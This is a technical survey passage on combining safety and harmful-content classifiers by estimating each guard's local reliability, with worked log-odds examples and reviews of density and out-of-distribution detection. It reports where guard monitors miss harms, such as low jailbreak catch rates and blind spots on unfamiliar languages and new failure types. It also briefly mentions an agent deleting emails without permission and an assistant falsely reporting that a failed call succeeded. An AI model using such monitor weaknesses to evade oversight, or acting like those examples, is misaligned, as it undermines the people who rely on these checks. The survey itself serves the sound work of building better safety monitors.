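# Local reliability estimates for ensembles of harmful-content and safety classifiers

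## What it means to trust a safety classifier on one input

A safety classifier reads a prompt, a response or a whole conversation and labels it safe or unsafe. An ensemble combines the outputs of several classifiers, called its members, into one verdict. Most ensembles keep each member's influence the same for every input, although a classifier that recognises requests for weapons may miss instructions hidden in an email. An ensemble can instead vary a member's influence with the input if it can estimate the member's local reliability, which is the probability that the member's verdict is correct on inputs like the current one. Researchers estimate that probability from the classifier's record on similar labelled examples, from the amount of training data near the input, or with another model that predicts whether the verdict is correct. Few studies have tested this weighting on safety classifiers,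 and much of the evidence covers only one part of the method.

### Guard models and thresholds

The usual safety classifier for language models is a guard model, often a language model fine-tuned only to label content. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, written in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes some of the guards it compares, distinguishes input guards from output guards. An input guard screens the prompt before the main model reads it, and an output guard screens the answer before the user reads it. Some guards, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, take a written policy together with the content, while others use a fixed list of harms learned in training.

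*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a typical safety classifier. The model receives a task definition, a safety policy, a list of harm categories, the dialogue and a required output format. It returns one of three labels (safe, controversial or unsafe) and a category of harm. When it classifies a response, it also reports whether the assistant refused. The operator can choose strict mode, which counts controversial inputs as unsafe, or loose mode, which counts them as safe.

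Many guards return a numerical score rather than a verdict. Member m flags input x when its score s_m(x) is at least its threshold t_m. A higher threshold blocks fewer harmless inputs but misses more harmful ones. This adjustment works only if the scores are spread out. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) found that 99.8% of the scores from a guard that writes out its reasoning before its verdict were zero or one, so moving the threshold between those values would change almost no verdicts.

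### Why guards err on different inputs

Developers train guards with different examples and different definitions of harm. The Qwen Team compared two open guards, WildGuard and ShieldGemma-9B, by F1, a score that combines the share of unsafe inputs caught with the share of flags that are correct. WildGuard scored higher on WildGuardTest, a test set from its own developers (88.9 to 54.2), but lower on OpenAI's moderation set (72.1 to 82.1).

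Policy differences explain a good part of such gaps. On the OpenAI set, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scores 80.7 in loose mode and 68.3 in strict mode; on Aegis, it scores 76.3 in loose mode and 90.8 in strict mode. Both modes use the same network and differ only in how they treat borderline cases. Labels depend on policy too. The audit in *CourtGuard* (2026) reversed benchmark labels that contradicted the policy under test, without calling the original labels wrong. A member's record therefore depends on whose labels it is scored against.

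A detector's reliability also depends on the kind of prompt. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested two widely used detectors on several kinds of malicious prompt. Llama Guard flagged 97.4% of direct harmful requests but only 28.9% of jailbreaks (prompts that try to talk a model out of its safety rules) and 15.2% of attempts to extract hidden information. Prompt Guard 2 flagged 36.7%, 48.5% and 100% of the same three groups. An ensemble that could identify the kind of prompt could therefore rely on the detector that catches more of that kind.

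Ensemble members can also make the same errors, and shifting trust from one to another gains little where all of them are weak. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested guard models against the published rules of online platforms. On its Instagram rules, their average F1 was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation.

### Fixed rules and weights that depend on the input

Suppose three members of an ensemble score an input 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2, and the threshold is 0.5. Averaging the scores gives 0.47, which passes the input, and a majority vote also passes it by two to one. Taking the maximum gives 0.9, which flags it. *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026) uses a plain majority vote of nine models per subtask to label German tweets, on the reasoning that different models make different errors.

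Unlike the other rules, the maximum rule raises more false alarms than a single member does. If each of three members wrongly flags 1% of safe inputs, independently of the others, the maximum flags 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%, and the operator must raise the threshold to compensate. The rule also doesn't help when members make the same mistakes. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, found that the maximum of five guards trained on the same data caught slightly fewer unfamiliar failures than one guard did, because the five outputs were highly correlated.

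The next simplest method gives each classifier a fixed weight. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026), which detects image models specialised for child sexual abuse material, learns non-negative weights on a validation set and applies the same weights to every input. Stacking is more complex and trains a second classifier on the members' scores. In *LLM Safety From Within*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) stacked harm detectors that read the activations (internal vectors) of different language models. The best of their eleven combinations reached an average F1 of 87.7, against 86.7 for the best single detector, but the gain did not hold generally. One pair scored 85.2, below both of its members.

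A stacked combiner can treat a score of 0.9 differently depending on the other members' scores. But it receives only scores, so two inputs with the same scores get the same verdict, even if one is an English threat and the other is a failed tool call.

Input-dependent weighting removes that restriction. The combined score becomes S(x) = Σ w_m(x) s_m(x), where the weights sum to one and change with x. In the example above, weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give a score of 0.71, which flags the input. If the first member has a poor record on similar inputs, its weight might fall to 0.1 and the other two weights become 0.45 each. The score is then 0.32 and the input passes. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) uses a neural network to weight each detector's prediction instead of taking a plain average. Routing is the extreme case, in which most weights are zero. In *Triaging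 Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue for routing because different harms need different decision boundaries. Their example is an agent that deletes emails without permission, which breaks a rule of agent safety but produces no offensive content.

### Local reliability and four signals of it

The quantity that should govern the weights is

r_m(x) = P(member m is correct | x).

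In practice, r_m(x) is the share of a guard's verdicts that are correct on inputs fitting some description of x, such as its position among other examples. The description is needed because a fixed guard either labels a single text correctly or does not, which leaves little room for probability. The labels also add some uncertainty. When Mo and colleagues had three language models label 32,460 samples, the models did not fully agree on safety and category for 12,327 of them, and people had to decide. There is a separate theoretical rule, based on log-odds, for how fast a vote's weight should grow with r_m(x).

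Researchers use four signals in place of the unknown r_m(x), and these measure different things.

A member's own confidence is the probability it assigns to its verdict. It requires no extra computation, but it comes from the same network whose error is in question. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) counts overconfident errors, meaning wrong verdicts given with more than 90% confidence, and finds that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, among the strongest classifiers in its tests, give less reliable confidence than its own model. Even accurate probabilities don't guarantee a reliable verdict, because the verdict also depends on the threshold. If a guard's probabilities match observed frequencies and its threshold is 0.9, an input with a 0.8 probability of being harmful passes as safe, and that verdict is right only one time in five.

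The most direct estimate of a member's reliability on an input is its accuracy on nearby labelled examples. The system finds the examples closest to the input (its neighbourhood) in a reference set that the members did not train on, and counts how many the member judged correctly. The estimate is coarse. If the member judged 14 out of 20 correctly, the estimate is 0.70, with a standard error of about 0.10.

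The density of training data near an input measures only how familiar the input is. It doesn't take into account the labels or the classifier's verdicts, and a classifier can be wrong in a dense region, for instance where safe and unsafe texts share a vocabulary.

Disagreement is a property of the ensemble, so when two members return opposite verdicts, it doesn't show which one is wrong. Even when all members agree, they may all be wrong.

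A player might write in a game's chat that he will snipe the warlord from the roof tonight. Guard A labels this a threat with confidence 0.97. Its training data contain thousands of real threats in similar words, so density is high. Guards B and C also flag the message, so there is no disagreement. But guard A judged only 6 of the 20 nearest reference examples correctly, and most of those 20 are game chat. Confidence, density and agreement all support the flag, which is wrong because the player is talking about the game. Only the local record counts against it. If the reference set had contained no game chat, the nearest examples would have been real threats, and the local record would have wrongly supported the flag too.

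### Two uses of novelty

An input far from the training data is out-of-distribution (OOD), and an OOD detector scores how far an input is from that data. A system can use this score in two ways that are easy to confuse.

An unfamiliar input can lower an ensemble's trust in one of its members. Suppose a guard trained on English gives a Swahili conversation a score of 0.1, which means safe. The ensemble then reduces the guard's weight and relies more on a member trained on Swahili data, or it abstains and passes the case to a person. The guard's unfamiliarity with Swahili is not evidence that the conversation is harmful. If the input is equally unfamiliar to every member, their relative weights stay the same, and the ensemble can account for the unfamiliarity only by abstaining.

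The other use treats novelty as evidence of harm. Feng and colleagues add an OOD score to the guard's harm score, so a sufficiently unfamiliar input crosses the threshold regardless of the guard's score. They describe the guard as a test of whether a conversation is safe and the detector as a test of whether it has been seen before. In their example, a function call fails but the assistant tells the user it succeeded. The guard, whose training examples contained only successful and harmless calls, passes the conversation, but the detector flags the error message as unfamiliar. The example makes the method look more effective than it was in testing, since none of the combinations they tried on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 caught even 3% of the conversations in that test set.

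Adding a detector for unusual inputs to a guard classifier is different from weighting the guard by its reliability, and it typically causes different errors. One such detector used Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's activations lie from those of the training data. Combined with the guard, it flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili, while the guard alone flagged none. Adding twenty harmless Swahili examples to the detector's data reduced that rate to 7.6%, so the error takes little data to fix once someone has noticed it.

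### Measuring detection and measuring reliability

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is hard to compare across test sets with different shares of unsafe inputs. For example, a test set might have 1,000 safe and 100 unsafe inputs, with a threshold that flags 10 of the safe ones, a false positive rate of 1%. If the classifier also flags 60 of the unsafe inputs, recall at that rate is 60%, precision (the share of flags that are right) is 60/70, or 86%, and F1 is 0.71. If the test set had 10,000 safe inputs instead, the same classifier would still have 60% recall at a 1% false positive rate, but it would raise 100 false alarms, so precision would drop to 38% and F1 to 0.46.

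AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random unsafe input scores above a random safe one, so it needs no threshold. With unsafe scores of 0.9 and 0.4 and safe scores of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, five of the six pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is 0.83; random scoring gives 0.5. Because it averages over all thresholds, AUROC can be high even when the guard fails at the strict threshold an operator needs. Na found that the reasoning guard with polarised scores kept only about a tenth of its recall at a 1% false positive rate.

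The same measure can grade a reliability signal by how often a correct verdict gets higher confidence than a wrong one. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) uses it this way. For one model, Jev-full, all six values exceeded 0.61 and one reached 0.728, so its confidence was informative but far from decisive. For another, Laya, confidence often failed to separate correct verdicts from wrong ones.

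Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy when verdicts are grouped by confidence. If a guard is 90% confident on 100 inputs and right on 70, and 60% confident on another 100 and right on 65, the gaps are 0.20 and 0.05 and the ECE is 0.125. *Safety-Flag* (2026) reports ECEs from 0.127 to 0.368 for language models used as moderators. The average hides large differences between types of input. Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the worst ECE, had an error of 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on the harmless ones it wrongly flagged.

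Calibration cannot stand in for local reliability, mainly because overconfidence on some inputs can cancel underconfidence on others. A guard that is always 80% confident, but right on 95% of English inputs and 65% of equally many Swahili inputs, has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. Yet its confidence is 15 points too low for English and 15 points too high for Swahili.

### What a test holds out

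All these figures depend on how the test data relate to the training data. A held-out sample comes from the same datasets as the training examples, a held-out dataset comes from a source not used in training, and a held-out type of harm does not appear in any of the training data.

Fomin trained probes, small classifiers on another model's activations, to detect malicious prompts. AUROC was 0.997 on held-out samples, but fell to 0.912 when he removed each dataset from training in turn and tested on it. Most of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a classifier could score well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from, and a separate probe identified the source 89% of the time. Local reliability estimates are vulnerable to the same problem. If the reference set shares its sources with the test set, an input's neighbours will tend to come from its own dataset,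 and the classifiers' accuracy on those neighbours will look more informative than it would on new traffic.

Mo and colleagues also held out whole sources. The F1 of a fine-tuned Qwen3Guard-8B fell from 91.3 on held-out samples to 36.9 on the unseen sources, while its accuracy fell only from 89.0% to 81.5%. One of the two unseen sources, ToxicChat, consists mostly of harmless prompts, so part of the drop in F1 probably comes from the mix of inputs.

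The test of new harms is harder to build, because commercial guards have already trained on most known ones. Feng and colleagues trained their own guards on data that left out seven kinds of failure, among them jailbreaks, extreme sycophancy and insecure code. At a 1% false positive rate a guard caught 90.8% of familiar unsafe conversations and on average 31.3% of the seven new kinds. (The average of 38.8% that they report for this guard also counts the familiar conversations.)

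Few experiments test local weighting in full, by weighting or routing guard models separately for each input. The other evidence is partial. Mathematical results give the conditions under which local weighting must beat fixed weights, but cannot establish that real guards meet them. Experiments on classifier selection test the use of nearby records, mostly on tasks other than safety. Studies that add out-of-distribution (OOD) scores to a guard mostly test whether novelty indicates harm. Studies that predict whether a verdict is correct test an estimate of r_m(x) that an ensemble could use, but usually don't build the ensemble. Audits and reports from deployed systems can show where a signal fails, but seldom compare weighting rules.

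## What theory says about weighting by local evidence

An ensemble that has estimated each member's local reliability needs a rule for turning those estimates into weights. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush derived the best rule for a simple case in 1982. In *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, Berend and Kontorovich (2013) prove again that this rule is best and study how well it works when the reliabilities are estimated from a limited sample.

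### The log-odds rule

Let v_m be member m's vote, +1 for unsafe and −1 for safe, and let p_m be the probability that the vote is correct. The simple case assumes that the members err independently, that each is as reliable on safe inputs as on unsafe ones, and that half of all inputs are unsafe. The odds that an input is unsafe then start at one. By Bayes' theorem, each vote for unsafe multiplies the odds by p_m/(1 − p_m), and each vote for safe divides them by the same factor. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

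log-odds of unsafe = Σ v_m log(p_m / (1 − p_m)).

The ensemble flags the input when the sum is positive. This picks the more probable label for every pattern of votes, so no other rule that uses only the votes makes fewer errors on average. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) restates the result as choosing the label whose voters have the larger total log-odds.

A member that is right half the time gets a weight of zero. The weight is 1.39 at an accuracy of 0.80, 2.94 at 0.95 and 4.60 at 0.99. A member that is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, so its vote counts for the other side.

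The local version of the rule replaces p_m with r_m(x). The derivation still holds if the same assumptions are true among inputs like x. If the ensemble also used the true r_m(x), local weights would do at least as well as fixed ones, because they would produce the more probable label in every region. They would do better only in regions where they changed a verdict.

### Rare harms and two error rates

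Berend and Kontorovich consider independence the only truly restrictive assumption, since it is easy to estimate from data how common each label is. For safety classifiers, it is also a poor assumption that each member is equally reliable on safe and unsafe inputs. Suppose 1% of inputs are unsafe and a broken guard never flags anything. It is right 99% of the time, so the rule gives it a weight of 4.60, enough to outvote three members that are each 80% accurate. Yet its vote carries no information, because it is the same for every input.

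The remedy is to keep two rates for each member. Let a_m be its recall on unsafe inputs, b_m its false positive rate on safe ones, and π the share of inputs that are unsafe. Bayes' theorem then gives

log-odds of unsafe = log(π / (1 − π)) + Σ log(a_m / b_m) over members that flag + Σ log((1 − a_m) / (1 − b_m)) over members that pass.

With a_m = 1 − b_m and π = 1/2, this reduces to the simple rule. The broken guard always passes, so it now contributes log(1/1), or zero. A guard with 60% recall and a 1% false positive rate contributes 4.09 when it flags and −0.91 when it passes, so its flag is much stronger evidence than its pass. If 1% of inputs are unsafe, the sum starts at −4.60. One flag raises the probability of harm to 38%, and two independent flags raise it to 97%.

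An operator can also move the cut-off. If a missed harm is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, flagging every input whose probability of harm exceeds 1/21, or about 5%, minimizes expected loss.

In the local version, a_m, b_m and π all depend on x, which makes them harder to estimate than a single accuracy. If 1% of traffic is harmful, the 20 nearest examples contain 0.2 unsafe examples on average, so most neighbourhoods provide no evidence about recall. The ensemble would have to look up the nearest unsafe and nearest safe examples separately, and the unsafe ones may be much farther away. Adding unsafe examples to the reference set makes recall easier to estimate, but the ensemble must then get π from another source.

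### Errors that members share

Suppose guards B and C each have an accuracy of 0.80 under the simple rule's assumptions, and both flag an input. If their errors are independent, the two flags raise the odds of harm by a factor of 16. If C always copies B, C's flag adds no information and the factor is 4. More generally, if ρ is the correlation between B being correct and C being correct, the probability that both are right is 0.64 + 0.16ρ and the probability that both are wrong is 0.04 + 0.16ρ. The factor is the ratio of these probabilities, so at ρ = 0.5 it is 0.72/0.12, or 6.

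The log-odds rule adds 1.39 twice and gets 2.77 in every case, although the correct total at ρ = 0.5 is 1.79. This difference can change the verdict. Suppose guard A, which has an accuracy of 0.90 and errors independent of the other two, passes the input. Its weight of 2.20 is less than 2.77 but more than 1.79. Double counting is a practical concern for guard models because the five guards that Feng and colleagues trained on the same data had highly correlated outputs.

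An exact correction needs the probability of every pattern of votes, separately for safe and unsafe inputs. Five members can produce 32 patterns, and a neighbourhood of 20 examples is far too small to estimate their probabilities.

Local estimates remove the correlation that arises when classifiers err more often in the same regions. Suppose two guards are each right on 95% of English inputs and 65% of an equal number of Swahili inputs, and their errors are independent within each language. Across all inputs, their correctness has a correlation of 0.14 because both guards err more often on Swahili. That correlation disappears when the ensemble estimates reliability separately for each language. Correlation from shared training examples or a shared base model can remain within each region.

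### A worked example

Suppose guard A passes an input that guards B and C flag. On the whole reference set, A has an accuracy of 0.95, and B and C each have 0.80. Under the simple rule, A's weight is 2.94 and the weights of B and C total 2.77, so the ensemble passes the input, with only a 54% probability that it is safe. Because A's weight exceeds the other two combined, the ensemble would follow A on every input.

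The records on similar inputs are quite different. Among the 20 nearest reference examples, A judged 11 correctly, B 16 and C 14. These local accuracies of 0.55, 0.80 and 0.70 give weights of 0.20, 1.39 and 0.85. B and C now outweigh A by 2.23 to 0.20, so the ensemble flags the input.

With only twenty examples, the estimate of A's local accuracy is rough, with a standard error of √(0.55 × 0.45 / 20), or about 0.11. But a guard with a true accuracy of 0.95 in this region would judge 11 or fewer of 20 correctly less than once in a million samples, so A's decline is real if the neighbours resemble the input. Raising A's accuracy alone by two standard errors, to 0.77, would give it a weight of 1.22 and would not change the verdict. A would then win only if the estimates for B and C were also too high, each by slightly more than one standard error.

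If the local accuracies are right, following A would give the correct verdict on 55% of these inputs, and following B would give it on 80%. With local weights, the ensemble always follows B, because B's weight is larger than those of A and C combined. If such inputs make up 4% of traffic, total accuracy rises by one percentage point.

### Shrinkage and the choice of fallback

Using the raw local record creates a problem when a member has judged all 20 neighbours correctly. Its estimated accuracy is 1, its weight is infinite, and it overrules everyone else. Berend and Kontorovich avoid this with a prior that acts like a set of imaginary past verdicts. If the prior contains α correct and β wrong verdicts, and the local record contains c correct and e wrong ones, the weight is

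log((α + c) / (β + e)).

They prove that this weight gives the best decision when each member's accuracy comes from the assumed Beta prior. They couldn't calculate how often the resulting vote would be wrong, and leave that as an open problem.

An ensemble can use each member's global accuracy as the prior. With a prior worth 20 examples, A starts with 19 correct and 1 wrong, and B and C each start with 16 correct and 4 wrong. Adding the local records gives A 30 correct and 10 wrong, which moves its estimated accuracy from 0.55 to 0.75, closer to its global accuracy of 0.95. The ensemble still flags the input.

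If the neighbours are so far away that together they count as only 0.2 of an example, A's record becomes 19.11 correct and 1.09 wrong. That is almost the same as its prior, so the ensemble passes the input again.

| Basis of the weights | A (safe) | B (unsafe) | C (unsafe) | B and C together | Verdict and its probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global accuracy | 2.94 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 2.77 | Safe, 54% |
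| Local record | 0.20 | 1.39 | 0.85 | 2.23 | Unsafe, 88% |
| Shrunk, effective count 20 | 1.10 | 1.39 | 1.10 | 2.48 | Unsafe, 80% |
| Shrunk, effective count 0.2 | 2.86 | 1.39 | 1.38 | 2.77 | Safe, 52% |

Where data are sparse, the fallback value determines the verdict. Suppose the ensemble shrank every member's estimated accuracy towards 0.5 instead of towards that member's global accuracy, again with a prior worth 20 examples. At an effective count of 0.2, it would put the probability of harm at 50.4% and flag the input. The votes and neighbours are the same as before, and only the assumed accuracy in unfamiliar regions differs. Both probabilities are so close to one half that abstaining would be more sensible than either verdict.

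The verdict also depends on the strength of the prior. In this example it switches at an effective count of about 0.5, because A's lead under the global weights is small. A larger lead would take more local evidence to overturn. A prior worth 20 examples also implies that A's accuracy varies between regions with a standard deviation of about 0.05, which makes a true local accuracy of 0.55 almost impossible. A designer who expects large differences between regions should choose a weaker prior.

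Berend and Kontorovich used simulations with five voters to test how small samples affect the weights. In one simulation, each voter's accuracy was equally likely to be anything from zero to one. Log-odds weights computed directly from the observed record needed about 60 examples per voter before they beat a simpler weight, the observed accuracy minus one half. Log-odds weights computed with a prior beat both at every sample size. Guards vary less in accuracy than these voters, so the figure of 60 doesn't apply to them directly, but it is a reason to avoid raw log-odds weights estimated from a neighbourhood of 20 examples.

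The formal guarantee requires far more data. Under its bound, about 9,800 examples for A and 2,500 each for B and C are enough to estimate all three weights to within 0.5 of their true values with 95% probability. Fewer may be enough in practice. A needs the most examples because its errors are rare and its weight depends on how rare they are.

### Density as a measure of support

The effective count comes from a kernel, a function that gives nearer examples more weight. With a Gaussian kernel, the effective count at x is

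N(x) = Σ exp(−d_j² / 2h²),

where d_j is the distance from x to reference example j, and the bandwidth h sets how quickly weight falls with distance. An example identical to the input counts as 1, and an example just over three bandwidths away counts as about 0.01. Twenty examples at that distance therefore have an effective count of 0.2. A more familiar formula, Kish's effective sample size, divides the squared sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. It would give 20 here, because it measures how evenly the weights are spread and ignores how small they all are.

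The nearest-neighbour density estimate measures much the same thing. It finds the radius r_k(x) that is just large enough to include k examples, and divides the share of the data inside by the volume:

f_k(x) = k / (n · v_D · r_k(x)^D).

Here n is the number of examples, D is the number of dimensions and v_D is the volume of a ball of radius one. In two dimensions, doubling the radius cuts the density to a quarter. In an embedding with 768 dimensions, it divides the density by 2^768, a number with 232 digits. In practice, the radius or the logarithm of the density is therefore easier to work with.

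Neither formula includes a label or a verdict. In the worked example, A, B and C share one reference set and one input, so the density around that input is the same for all three. Their local accuracies still differ, at 0.55, 0.80 and 0.70. Density indicates how much evidence supports each estimate, so it should control how far the ensemble moves from the fallback towards the local record, while the record should determine the direction.

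Each member also has its own training data, and a member may well be more accurate where those data are dense. This needs to be tested, because the relation can be weak. *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error* (2023) tested an image classifier on sets of corrupted photographs and measured how far each set lay from the training data. Two sets lay at nearly equal distances, 87.63 and 88.35, but accuracy was 66.53% on the first and 47.73% on the second. The comparison covers whole test sets rather than single inputs, but distance would have been almost no help in predicting this difference in accuracy.

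*Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) combines an example's neighbours with the classifier's output in a way that fits this division of labour. On one dataset, its method generally lowered the confidence assigned to misclassified examples at all local densities, and lowered it more where the density was higher.

### Distance and smoothness

Using neighbours to estimate a member's reliability, r_m, assumes that it changes gradually. Suppose r_m can change by at most L for each unit of distance. If the neighbours are at an average distance d from x, their true average reliability can differ from r_m(x) by at most L × d. The total uncertainty is this amount plus the sampling error.

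Suppose A's record is 11 out of 20 and L is 0.5. If the neighbours are 0.1 away, distance adds 0.05 to a sampling error of 0.22 (two standard errors), so A's reliability lies roughly between 0.28 and 0.82. If they are 1 away, distance adds 0.5, and the same record is consistent with any reliability from zero to one.

Using more neighbours reduces the sampling error, but the added neighbours lie farther away. More reference data reduce both the error and the distance, though slowly when the data have many dimensions. If examples spread evenly over a ten-dimensional space, halving the distance to the nearest ones takes about 1,000 times as many examples.

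Without a limit like L, the data place no restriction on reliability outside the region they cover. Two guards could give the same verdicts on every reference example, none of which is in Swahili, while one is right on 95% of Swahili inputs and the other on 5%. No method can distinguish these guards using the reference examples, and collecting more English examples wouldn't help. Statisticians call a quantity like reliability on Swahili inputs "not identified".

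The reference set also can't confirm the value of L in a region it doesn't cover. L may be large for text, because removing the word "not" from a message can reverse its correct label while barely moving its embedding. Falling back on global accuracy assumes that it holds in the uncovered region, which is probably optimistic given how far recall fell on new kinds of failure in Feng and colleagues' test.

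### The Trust Score

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, use nearby labels to estimate whether a single verdict is reasonable. Their method first divides the training examples by label. Within each label it removes a chosen fraction α of the examples, those in the least dense areas, since these may be outliers. It then calculates

The Trust Score for an input x is the distance from x to the nearest remaining example of any label other than the predicted one, divided by the distance from x to the nearest remaining example of the predicted label.

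If the nearest unsafe example is 0.2 away and the nearest safe one is 0.6 away, a classifier that flags the input scores 3 and one that passes it scores 1/3. A low score means the input looks more like examples of a label the classifier rejected than examples of the label it chose.

The guarantee concerns agreement with the Bayes-optimal classifier, which always gives the more probable label. It holds for large enough samples, under these conditions:

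- Every label has a positive probability, and the inputs stay within a bounded region.
- The examples of each label lie on or near a smooth surface of lower dimension, with a share of noise smaller than α. Their density must also behave regularly at the edge of the dense region.
- For some margin γ, whenever the distance to one label's dense region is less than 1 − γ times the distance to another's, the closer label is the more probable one.

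Ignoring estimation error, a score below 1 − γ then means that the classifier disagrees with the Bayes-optimal one, and a score above 1/(1 − γ) means that it agrees. With γ = 0.2, scores between 0.8 and 1.25 are inconclusive.

A verdict can agree with the optimal classifier and still be wrong. If messages of some kind are real threats 55% of the time, the optimal classifier flags them all and is wrong on 45% of them. Those wrong flags can get high scores without violating the guarantee. The condition on distance can also fail. If the joke about sniping a warlord is closest to real threats in the training data but is probably harmless, a wrong flag gets a high score.

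The score has another limitation as an ensemble weight. With only two labels and one shared representation, all members that return the same verdict get the same score, so it doesn't distinguish B's flag from C's. It acts like an extra vote from a nearest-neighbour classifier. Members that agree can get different scores only if the ensemble computes the scores from different representations or training sets, such as each guard's own activations. Local accuracy avoids the problem because it uses neighbours to judge each classifier rather than to classify the input. Cruz, Zakane and colleagues (2018) draw this distinction in *Dynamic Ensemble Selection VS K-NN*, but they warn that such methods are very sensitive to how the neighbourhood is defined.

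In experiments on five small benchmark datasets, Jiang and colleagues found that the Trust Score identified correct and incorrect verdicts better than the classifiers' own confidence did. Its advantage shrank as the classifier became more accurate. On larger image datasets it offered little or no improvement, and they describe the result on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photograph, as essentially negative. Their theory permits good results in high-dimensional spaces, such as those of guard embeddings, if the data really have few degrees of freedom, but these experiments don't suggest that one can rely on this.

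### Density depends on the representation

Density depends on the coordinates used to represent the inputs, even though low density seems a natural definition of unfamiliarity. If a new representation stretches a region to ten times its volume, the density of the examples there falls to a tenth. In general, an invertible change of representation f divides the density at x by the absolute value of the Jacobian determinant of f at x, which measures the local stretching.

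Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that for almost any ranking of the inputs from familiar to strange, they can construct an invertible representation in which density reproduces that ranking. Because the representation is invertible, it keeps all the information in the original. They can also swap the densities of an ordinary point and an anomalous one without changing the overall distribution. These results hold even if the density model is perfect, so better training can't fix the problem.

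Their pixel example needs no artificial change of coordinates. In an image that is mostly black with a few white pixels, a viewer would pick out the white ones as unusual. But the white pixels all fall within a tiny range of colours, while the black ones spread over a larger range, so their densities are equal. The density method therefore treats the white pixels as normal and flags a particular dark grey as unusual.

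The proofs assume continuous inputs, a density above zero everywhere and a region of possible inputs without holes or dents. Text is discrete, so the proofs don't apply to it directly, although Le Lan and Dinh point out that tokenisation and other choices of encoding are arbitrary in a similar way. Embeddings and activations are continuous, so the warning applies to them more directly. Still, the result shows only that misleading representations exist. A learned embedding could be a good one, but measuring density in it can't show that it is.

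Le Lan and Dinh suggest comparing two densities instead of using one. One density describes normal data, and the other describes a background from which anomalies might come. The stretching affects both equally, so their ratio stays the same, but the designer has to guess the background in advance.

Local accuracy also depends on the representation, because changing the representation changes the input's neighbours. Here, however, labels are available, so developers can test several representations and keep the one in which a member's accuracy on a held-out example's neighbours best predicts whether it classifies that example correctly. This test is informative only about the kinds of input in the held-out set.

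### When unfamiliar data look more likely

Many generative models assign a likelihood to any input, which offers another way to estimate density. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) found that this likelihood alone can't identify the training data or inputs like them. Models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers from the SVHN dataset than to CIFAR-10 images. The paper's analysis predicts the same failure for a restricted version of Glow that changes volume equally everywhere, whatever parameters training finds, provided the model's underlying density has a standard log-concave shape. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) adds that the problem arises particularly when the unfamiliar data are simpler than the training data.

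Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, attribute the failure to a property of high-dimensional distributions. A standard Gaussian in 768 dimensions is densest at its centre, but nearly all samples lie about 28 units away from it. A point at the centre therefore has a very high likelihood but is unlike ordinary samples. Their test flags inputs whose likelihood is either too high or too low compared with the usual values for the training data. It caught several of the difficult cases, but Le Lan and Dinh's objection still applies, because their constructions make typicality tests fail as well as tests of low density.

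These experiments used generative models of images, and a guard that measures distances between embeddings might not fail in the same way. But they do show that high likelihood does not, in general, imply that an input is familiar. Any weighting scheme that treats a language model's likelihood as a sign of familiar text relies on that inference.

### When a system can learn to detect novelty

A more general question is whether any method can learn to recognise unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones alone. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extend a 2022 paper whose answer was mostly no. They call out-of-distribution detection learnable if some algorithm, given enough familiar data, comes arbitrarily close to the best available detector for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar distributions considered.

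If every combination is possible, no algorithm meets this standard, except in trivial cases, because the familiar and unfamiliar distributions can overlap. When an input could come from either, a detector must make some errors, and the best compromise depends on how often unfamiliar inputs occur, which an algorithm can't infer from the training data. Even without overlap, detection is not learnable in general if the available detectors have limited flexibility (a finite VC dimension) and can accept infinitely many inputs as familiar.

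Fang and colleagues also find conditions under which OOD detection is learnable. One is a finite set of possible inputs and a sufficiently flexible class of detectors. If there are only finitely many possible familiar distributions, detection is learnable exactly when, for each one, a single detector can be nearly optimal on the familiar data and on all the unfamiliar distributions that might accompany it. They conclude that nobody should expect one OOD algorithm to work everywhere.

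Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reply that the standard is too pessimistic for many realistic cases. They relax it by letting the necessary sample size depend on the distribution. Even under the relaxed standard, detection isn't always learnable when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. It is learnable if the two are always more than some known distance τ apart, or if they don't overlap and either distribution has a density that changes smoothly enough (Hölder continuity, with known constants).

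If the gap τ is known, the general procedure becomes a nearest-neighbour rule that accepts an input as familiar if it lies within τ of a training example and rejects it otherwise. The rule never accepts an unfamiliar input, because all unfamiliar inputs are farther away than that. Its only errors are rejections of familiar inputs that have no training example within τ, and these become rarer as the sample grows.

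Whether safety data have such a gap probably depends on how new inputs differ from the training data. Swahili conversations may well lie far from an English training set. A new jailbreak in ordinary English may lie very close to harmless requests, in which case no choice of τ separates them. Even a perfect OOD detector wouldn't determine the weights, because it would identify the inputs for which the ensemble has no local record but not which members to trust on them.

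## Selecting classifiers by their accuracy on similar examples

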